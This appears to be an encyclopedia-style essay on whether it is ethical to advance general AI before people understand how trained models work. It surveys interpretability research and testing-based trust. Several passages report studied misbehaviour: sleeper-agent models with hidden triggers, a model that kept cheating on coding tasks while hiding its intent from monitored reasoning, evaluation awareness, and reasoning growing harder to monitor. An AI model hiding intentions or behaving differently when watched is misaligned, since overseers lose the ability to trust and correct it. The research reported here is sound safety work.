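# Ethical objections to advancing general intelligence without understanding how the systems work

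## How learned systems are made, and what the objection claims

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data and feedback rather than from hand-written rules. The companies that train them cannot explain in detail why a given system produces a given output. Some researchers and philosophers consider this an ethical problem as well as a technical one. They hold that it is wrong to keep making these systems more capable before anyone understands how they work, and in particular to aim for systems that match or surpass people at intellectual work in general. Others answer that testing is enough, that understanding can develop as the work continues, or that stopping would be worse.

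### From written rules to trained numbers

In ordinary software, a programmer decides what the program will do and writes it down. The programmer of a checkers program, for example, might have it score each possible move by adding 5 points for every piece the move would gain and 1 point for every move it would leave open, then play the move with the highest score. If the program needlessly gives up a piece, the programmer can look at those two numbers and see why.

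In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described game-playing programs of this kind and then a kind that learns. A learning program stops occasionally to review the record of past games, works out which multipliers fit the won games better than the lost and drawn ones, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. The program set the final multipliers, but a person had chosen what to count, so anyone who read them at least knew what each one applied to.

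A large neural network removes that foothold too. It is a very long calculation, arranged in layers of small units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the total on through a simple fixed operation. The multipliers make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern language model has billions of them. They start out random, so an untrained network produces gibberish. Training then repeats four steps:

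1. Engineers run an example through the network, for instance a passage of text with the next word hidden, and the network produces an output.
2. A cost function compares that output with the wanted one and boils the difference down to a single number, the error.
3. A procedure called back-propagation works backwards through the layers and calculates, for each parameter, how fast the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. This rate is the slope.
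4. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the error.

The last step changes each parameter *w* by the rule new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope). If *w* is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new *w* is 0.48. A training run repeats this update an enormous number of times, each time adjusting all the parameters at once. Later stages use other targets, such as people's ratings of whole answers or an automatic check that a piece of code runs, but they also work by adjusting parameters.

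No one decides what a particular parameter is for. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the data and the cost function, and training adjusts the parameters to whatever values lower the error. This is why Chris Olah says these systems are "grown more than they are built", a remark reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic.

The usual word for the result, opacity, can mislead, because a network's makers hold every parameter in a file and can follow any calculation step by step. They lack an account of why billions of multiplications add up to one answer and not another. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, similarly distinguishes things nobody can reach, such as an object too distant for any telescope, from things that can be inspected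 but still defy analysis. The post argues that opacity comes with usefulness, because training can settle on whatever configuration works, and this freedom makes a network both powerful and hard to read. On this view, even a careful engineer would encounter opacity.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener first gave his paper as a lecture in December 1959. He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, and so must always stay under its maker's control. He used the checkers programs as a counterexample. He wrote that this kind of automation leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

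Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, eventually comprehend the behaviour of any machine they build. But he worried that machines may act faster than people can comprehend them, so that people understand what a machine did only after the task is over, when it is too late to change anything. He compared the operator to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

Wiener argued that the operator of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because his body sends him no signals about where his limbs are. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win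 on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in once a machine is running had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

Wiener's evidence of danger was thin. He had some checkers programs that were clumsy in the endgame, a few imagined cases, and fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice, which make a danger vivid without showing that it is likely. But he proposed a precise remedy, that our understanding of machines should develop *pari passu* (at the same pace) with their performance. This is milder than a call to stop, since either more study or slower building would satisfy it. He added only that nobody should assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

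His point about time scales now applies to the development of AI as well as to its operation. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models themselves, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, understanding now has to advance faster than before to keep pace with performance.

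### General intelligence, and three acts to judge separately

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, but definitions differ. The definition on the Blog of the APA requires only that a system match or outperform people across "multiple" types of cognitive task, which is a much lower bar than "most". OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as computers that think as well as people or better, and it declared in April 2026 that this was no longer theoretical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says New Model Adept At Making AI Better*. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which a system is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

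In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on a widely used index of benchmark scores, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. AI models are weaker at judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

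"Advancing" such systems can mean three things, and a person can condemn one while accepting another. Research produces knowledge, such as a better training method or an understanding of how a network stores facts. Training a more capable model creates a new system, at first inside one company. Release lets other people use it.

Companies already treat release as a separate decision. NDTV reported that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected technology firms in spring 2026 because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

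A model that is held back can still cause harm. Anthropic was soon investigating reports of unauthorised use of Mythos. Companies also use their unreleased models internally, and these are stronger than the public ones, as the AI forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment that thezvi quotes. OpenAI's safety rules reflect this. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that they set out the controls a model needs before the company may develop it further, as well as before it may deploy it. The objection to advancing what nobody understands therefore applies mainly to training, and it would still apply to a company that trained ever more capable models and released none of them.

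### From a risk to a wrong

How does opacity become danger? Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI, give a compact answer. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes*, reason in four steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk to humanity as a whole):

1. Until now, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the mechanisms that make it work.
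2. AI developers start from a random system and change it again and again towards the behaviour they want, so they do not understand the mechanisms that the finished system uses.
3. A system that nobody understands is more likely to have undesired consequences than one that people understand well.
4. If the system is powerful, those consequences may be catastrophic.

They conclude that very powerful technology which nobody understands is an unprecedented source of existential risk.

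The historical claim in step 1 supports the word "unprecedented". If engineers understand bridges and aircraft, the good safety record of those technologies is weak evidence about the safety of machines that engineers don't understand. Grace and colleagues doubt the claim, because drug developers seem to have made a lot of progress by trial and error. The argument doesn't need the claim, because the other three steps don't depend on how people developed earlier technology.

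They also point out a second, more serious weakness. Step 3 ranks the opaque system as riskier than the well-understood one but doesn't quantify either risk. If a well-understood system had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, an equally powerful opaque system could be a hundred times as dangerous and still have only a one-in-ten-million chance. The argument gives a reason to think that opacity raises the risk, but leaves open whether the risk is high.

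Agreeing on a number would not settle the ethics either. If everyone accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe, one person might still say that the work must stop, another that the cures and the wealth are worth the risk, and a third that only the people in danger have the right to decide. They accept the same facts but disagree about risk imposition, that is, about when some people may expose others to a chance of harm. None of the four steps covers that question, so an argument that the work is *wrong* also needs a moral premise.

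### The argument in full

With the moral premise added, the objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody, including their makers, understands how these systems produce their behaviour.
2. Without that understanding, nobody can rule out dangerous behaviour.
3. In very capable systems, such behaviour could gravely harm many people.
4. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk that one cannot bound, without their agreement or a sufficient justification.

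Conclusion: developers should not advance the capability of these systems until understanding improves.

Bounding a risk means putting an upper limit on how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. Airline passengers run some risk of death, but accident records put a limit on it, and the passengers chose to fly. The objectors say that people who live alongside a very capable system that nobody understands have neither a known limit on their risk nor a choice about taking it. Premise 2 is also more plausible as a claim about bounds, namely that without understanding a system, nobody can show that its chance of dangerous behaviour is acceptably small. Taken literally, the premise sets too high a standard, since engineers cannot rule out every dangerous failure of an aircraft either.

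The four premises need different kinds of support. Premises 1 and 2 are about the state of knowledge, so research could overturn them. Premise 3 is partly a forecast, and people who study the same companies disagree about how near such systems are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show systems far less capable on real work than the influential forecasts imply. If he is right, there is more time to understand the systems, but this doesn't refute premise 3, which gives no date. Premise 4 is the moral premise, and no measurement of a model could confirm or refute it.

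Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because premise 4 has two exceptions, agreement and sufficient justification, and the objector has to show that neither applies. People who think that stopping would be worse, perhaps because less careful developers would carry on, are claiming a justification, and they can do so while accepting that the systems are opaque and dangerous. People who trust testing reject premise 2, since they think that a long enough record of behaviour can limit a risk without any explanation of its causes. Others dispute the word "until" because they expect understanding to come as development continues. They may believe that researchers can learn how very capable models work only by studying such models, in which case a halt would delay the understanding needed to end it.

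The conclusion is also vague about how much understanding would be enough. Wiener's standard of equal pace would let capability grow as long as understanding grew with it. A stricter objector would want the existing gap between the two closed first. These standards lead to quite different policies, and the demand that developers "understand it first" could mean either.

The argument gives no reason to stop work on a small program that recommends films, because premise 3 is false of such a program. It also does not cover objections that do not depend on risk, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's argument in the 1970s that people should not hand some tasks to computers even if computers can do them.

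So far the conclusion is about what developers as a group should do. A person with a job offer from one of them needs a further premise:

5. Individuals should not take part in a wrongful project.

Someone can accept the rest of the argument and still reject this claim. A researcher might agree that the whole enterprise is wrong but join anyway, to try to make the models safer or because someone less worried would otherwise take the job. It is also unclear what counts as taking part. An engineer who trains the next model clearly takes part. The case is harder for a colleague who studies how the last model works, because that work provides the kind of understanding the conclusion requires, but the company may also use the findings to train a more capable successor.

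## What it means to understand a model, and how much is understood

Premise 1 of the objection is that nobody, including the developers, understands how the most capable AI systems produce their behaviour. Whether this is true depends on what counts as understanding. A developer might know how a model was made, predict what it will do, explain one of its answers, or know the mechanism behind all of them. People can have some of these kinds of understanding without the others.

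### Four kinds of understanding

AI companies know how they train their models, but they can't tell from this what any particular parameter will end up doing. They can also predict some behaviour without being able to explain it. As they make language models larger, the average error in guessing the next word falls smoothly, so they can forecast it. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that models' scores on many tests jump abruptly while the error declines smoothly, and that the error doesn't explain the jumps.

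Explaining a single output means tracing the internal steps that led from one question to one answer. This may not show what the model will do with the next question. Understanding the whole mechanism would cover every question, including ones nobody has asked yet. The objection depends mostly on this last kind of understanding, because a developer who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour has to know how the model would act in situations that haven't come up.

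### Kinds of opacity

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter for judging its results. He called it essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. Opacity is relative to what a person knows, so research can remove it unless it is essential. Premise 1 claims only that the systems are opaque, which does not require them to be essentially opaque.

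Jenna Burrell, a researcher who studies technology and society, separated three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its algorithm secret, or the people it affects may not be able to read code. The third source is a mismatch between the way a learned system works and the way people reason, which makes the system opaque even to an expert with full access to it. If a lender scores applicants with a short secret formula, its customers can't see how it decides, but its staff understand every decision. The developer of an open-weight model publishes all the parameters, and plenty of experts can read the files, but none of them can say in detail why the model gave a particular answer. Disclosure would help the lender's customers, but it would not remove the third kind of opacity, which is the kind premise 1 is about.

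In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel distinguished functional transparency (knowing the algorithm that the system as a whole follows), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened on one particular run, with its actual data and hardware). An engineer can log every multiplication that a neural network performs on one prompt, which is close to perfect run transparency, and still not know what algorithm the network is following. A programmer whose textbook sorting program gives one wrong answer because of a faulty memory chip knows the algorithm but not what happened on that run.

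### A network that researchers have explained

Nanda and colleagues provided the missing functional transparency for one very small network, a one-layer transformer that is far smaller than the transformers used as language models today. Its task was modular addition, in which a sum starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. The fixed number was 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

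Nobody gave the network a method. From its parameters, the researchers worked out that it adds by rotating points around a circle:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents the input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. It combines the two points by means of two identities from school trigonometry, which give the point for the sum:
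   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. It gives each possible answer *c* from 0 to 112 a score:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
   A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Here that happens when *c* is the right answer.
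4. It adds up the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

The simplest case, *k* = 1, shows why this works. Each unit is then a turn of about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37. A full turn leads back to the same angle, just as the sum starts again from 0. But with *k* = 1 alone, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The five values of *k* that the network uses separate the two answers clearly. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 38 about −2.

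The researchers then tested this account by altering the network's output. The error rose sharply when they deleted any of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula in step 3, fitted to the five frequencies, the error dropped to about a fifth of the original network's.

The account also showed that the network's ability had been developing long before its answers improved. For roughly the first 10,000 passes through the training data, the network did badly on pairs it had not seen, and then its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The rotation method had been forming since about pass 1,400, alongside memorised answers, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers. This is a harmless version of something objectors fear, an ability that develops while test scores stay flat.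 However, Nanda and colleagues found the early signs only after taking the finished network apart, and they had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

### Why the result does not carry over to large models

The analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network does only one thing, with a single circuit (a group of connected components that carry out a task together). Larger models have many more circuits, and bigger ones, for much harder tasks. The researchers also had a complete mathematical theory of what the network was supposed to do, which doesn't exist for tasks like giving good legal advice or writing a funny story.

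Even within modular addition, one explanation does not cover every network. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some small transformers use another method. They named the rotation method the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and works from there. Its score for an answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

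The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and shrinks towards zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre. So two networks can give the same answers by methods that have different weaknesses.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) pointed out that Zhong and colleagues had checked one layer of the Pizza network by running every possible input through it, which did not show how the layer worked. Such a check is easy with 12,769 inputs but impossible with everything a person might type into a chatbot. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Researchers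 were still revising their description of these networks, which can only add, two years after the first full explanation.

The difficulty is partly conceptual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, notes that several accounts of a mechanism can fit the same evidence. Researchers have not agreed on whether a behaviour should have one correct explanation or may have many.

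### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers had found single neurons in image-recognition networks that responded to recognisable things such as cars or wheels. Anthropic's researchers found a few such neurons in language models, but most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei explains that the models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which lets them learn more. Researchers call this superposition.

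For example, a layer with only two neurons can represent three concepts. The outputs of the two neurons mark a point on a flat sheet, and each concept can be a direction on the sheet instead of a single neuron, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is active, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and readings along the other two give −0.5, which the network can discard by treating negative numbers as zero. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works when few concepts are active together, which is usually the case because most passages of text have nothing to do with most subjects. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that interfere with one another only slightly.

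Superposition saves space, but it means that nobody can read off a concept by looking at one neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the concepts again:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the outputs of one layer, a list of numbers *x* for each word.
2. They train a second, simpler network to convert *x* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and then to rebuild an approximation *x̂* from *f*. Each entry in *f* is the strength of one feature, which the researchers hope will match one concept.
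3. In a standard version, this training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so that most entries stay at zero. The number λ sets the balance between them.
4. A person or an AI model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label.

Some of the features Anthropic found this way are subtle, such as one for music genres that express discontent. The researchers could also turn features up or down. When they amplified one model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

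The features found so far cover little of what a model represents. Anthropic found more than 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If he is right, the 30 million are about 3% of the total at best, though his figure is a guess and nobody knows the true total. Barez and colleagues also discuss faults in the features themselves. Some never activate, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

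### Tracing a single answer

A list of concepts does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers examined this in five steps:

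1. They trained a replacement model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku but has 30 million features in place of its ordinary neurons.
2. For this one prompt, they copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and added "error nodes" to make up the difference wherever the replacement fell short of the original.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer, and drew the result as a network of arrows, an attribution graph.
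4. They removed the arrows that mattered little and grouped related features by hand, under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".
5. They went back to the original model and changed those features to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless an internal step representing the state helped determine the answer.

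The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't explain the attention patterns because the researchers copied them from the model. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning that they show a particular mechanism operating in a particular context.

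Premise 2 of the objection is about ruling out dangerous behaviour, which requires proving that something is absent. Suppose researchers searched a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and found none. As Barez and colleagues point out, the original model could still contain one, since two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods.

### More modest aims and newer tools

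Some researchers responded by lowering their aims. In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, who had worked out how the addition network functions, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes starting from concrete safety problems and judging each method by whether it helps with them.

Detecting hidden behaviour is one such problem. Researchers have deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears, and standard tests missed the hidden behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that other researchers detected it from the models' internal activity. Such a detector can be useful even if nobody knows how the behaviour works.

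Anthropic has continued to look for larger structures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a small change to the model's internal state at one layer would alter its final state, at the current word and at later ones. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts filters out what is peculiar to any one prompt. Applying the average to a particular state gives a short list of words that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, whether or not it produces them this time.

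When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the question or the answer. When the researchers suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this activity to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

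The lens has been of some use for safety. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it turned up the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it turned up "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model could tell it was being tested (evaluation awareness). But the lens works mainly for concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment, its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it can read. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that captures the underlying structure only approximately. The lens could therefore produce a reassuring list of words even if dangerous processing were taking place in parts of the model that it can't read.

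Barez and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. Methods that need little computation work on large models but give a coarse picture, and detailed methods need too much computation. Training the replacement model that circuit tracing needs can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for the largest models. Tools that work in familiar conditions may also fail in new ones. The survey finds that many behaviours remain unexplained, and that the assumption that understanding makes models safer is "largely untested".

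### Reading what a model writes

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer a difficult question. People or a second model can check this text for signs of trouble, which is far easier than decoding billions of parameters. If the text reliably recorded how the model reached its answer, premise 1 would be much weaker.

A model's written reasoning is also an output, though, and it can leave out steps that matter. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally identified the state as Texas and answered "Austin" without writing "Texas". Training can also remove evidence from the written reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down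 its intention.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become harder to monitor with GPT-6 Astra. If so, the company has a more capable model whose reasoning it can follow less well, at least by this method. That falls short of Wiener's standard that understanding should keep pace with performance. Better tools for examining the model's internal workings might make up for the loss, but they would have to improve quickly.

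### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Amodei announced that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined a routine check, like a medical scan, that would have a high chance of revealing faults such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. He was more cautious about the field as a whole, saying he would bet strongly on such a scan within five to ten years, and he worried that very powerful AI might come first.

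His most encouraging evidence was a blind exercise. One team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The global workspace results are a further step in the same direction.

With 2027 only weeks away, the published evidence falls well short of the goal. A tool that loses accuracy in unfamiliar conditions is not yet reliable in the sense Amodei needs. It is also hard to tell whether a tool detects "most" problems, because that requires estimating how many it has missed. Researchers can count how many planted faults they find, but faults that arise by themselves may be harder to spot. Barez and colleagues say the field still lacks agreed benchmarks for comparing its methods, which they consider one of its most pressing open problems.

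### Yampolskiy's claim that some decisions are beyond explanation

Better research could change all of this, unless advanced AI is essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some of it will be, because a superintelligent system will make some decisions that no explanation can describe with 100% accuracy and still be understood by people.

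His example is a neural network that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be an accurate explanation but useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts is easier to follow, but it leaves out 98 others without which the decision might have been different. The dilemma gets worse when there are billions of factors.

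Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* binary digits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He reasons that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the full model, which makes it a kind of compression, and that some decisions cannot be compressed.

The counting result is correct, but it shows only that some strings resist compression, not that trained networks are among them. Training finds patterns in highly structured data, and the resulting network may have structure too. The modular addition network has more than 200,000 parameters, and Nanda and colleagues reduced what it does to five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry. This doesn't refute Yampolskiy, who accepts that people can explain simple systems in restricted domains, but it does reveal a problem with his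 standard, which demands 100%. The trigonometric formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, so even one of the most thoroughly explained networks in the field would fail.

An incomplete explanation can still be good enough for its purpose, depending on how much it omits and whether the omission matters. For example, a model might use 100 facts to decide a mortgage application, and the explanation might cite two of them. That explanation gives the applicant what she needs if no realistic change in the other 98 facts would have altered the decision. Otherwise it is misleading, and a researcher can find that out by varying those facts.

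Yampolskiy also argues that people may be unable to follow a correct explanation. He says ideas that require an IQ above 250 are out of reach because nobody has ever scored that high. This claim is weak because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure how difficult an idea is. His better point is that a proof can be too long for anyone to survey. People can sometimes check a long argument in parts, but it is unclear how far that would work for the decisions of a superintelligence.

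Yampolskiy (2024) extends the argument to forecasting in *On monitorability of AI*. He claims that no amount of monitoring could accurately predict some capabilities of advanced systems before they appear, though people may be able to predict others. The addition network fits both claims, since the signs of the coming jump were there, but the researchers learned what to look for only afterwards. His argument holds up only as a claim about degree. As models grow, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will probably leave out more, and developers should expect the omissions to matter sometimes.

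### How much understanding the objection needs

Premise 1 would be true but uninteresting if it meant that nobody has complete knowledge of these systems, because no engineer has complete knowledge of anything. A bridge engineer knows how much load the steel can bear, how it fails, and how much more load the bridge can carry than traffic will put on it, even though she doesn't know the position of every crystal in the steel. Her partial knowledge lets her predict how the bridge will behave under loads that nobody has yet put on it.

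The counterpart for AI would be knowing what kinds of internal mechanism could produce a given serious harm, being able to tell whether a particular model has one, and knowing how often that check gives the wrong answer. Researchers can do a little of this for behaviour they planted themselves, but not for the largest models in general. Premise 1 is therefore best read as the claim that nobody understands these systems well enough to say with known confidence what they will not do. The evidence up to November 2026 supports that claim, though the stronger claim that the systems are complete mysteries is false.

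Barez and colleagues warn against what they call the "complete understanding" trap, in which developers hold back a system until they can explain all of it. Waiting that long may be impractical, and it delays both the system's benefits and the experience of real use that could guide further research. They think partial understanding combined with other safeguards may be enough for ordinary services, but they make an exception for high-stakes uses. An objector can accept most of this, since the objection is about systems that could gravely harm many people.

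Understanding alone would also not be enough. Researchers who knew exactly how a model refuses a request would still have to decide which requests it should refuse. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that developers might never need to know how a system works if they had another way to guarantee that it is safe.

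## Whether testing can replace understanding

Premise 2 of the objection is that nobody can show that a system's chance of dangerous behaviour is acceptably small without understanding the system. The obvious reply is that people rightly rely on many things they don't understand. Doctors, for example, have prescribed some drugs for decades when nobody knew how they worked. Medicine is a better comparison for AI than air travel, because airline passengers know little about aerodynamics but someone at the manufacturer understands it.

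### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI systems that diagnose disease by comparing them to drugs that clinicians used without knowing how they worked. Clinicians gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. By then they had also used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and researchers were still unsure why it worked.

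Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials proved them wrong. Researchers expected large doses of vitamins to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they found more cancer and more deaths among those who took them and stopped the trial early. London concludes that when causes are only partly understood, careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation. He adds that rejecting a more accurate system because it is opaque leads to deaths that could have been avoided.

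The hardest case for the view that testing can replace understanding is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saves many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed a bed could have sent home the patients in most danger. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

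London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the danger lay in using those predictions to decide who needed care. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

London's argument is a good defence of narrow opaque systems, but this restriction makes it hard to extend to general intelligence. A diagnostic network has one task, which a trial can cover, whereas people value a general system largely because they can give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. Applied strictly, London's rule would forbid much of what people now do with chatbots.

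### Trust based on a reliable record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a good record might justify trust. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow that process. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence could establish its reliability:

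- **Verification and validation:** engineers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects core features of the model or comes from a poor simplification.
- **Track record:** they look at how earlier systems and methods of this kind have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge whether the results make sense.

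Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would do better. To explain an opaque system, engineers often build a second program that shows the factors behind its decisions. If nobody can follow the second program either, what it shows may be wrong, and users again need a reason to trust it. The replacement models that researchers use to interpret language models have the same weakness.

But they formally claim only that the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the earlier ones than if the earlier ones were good by luck. The claim doesn't specify how reliable the process has to be, which matters a great deal when one failure could be a disaster. They also say that reliable results don't settle what to do. If a system correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, and others will wait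 for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

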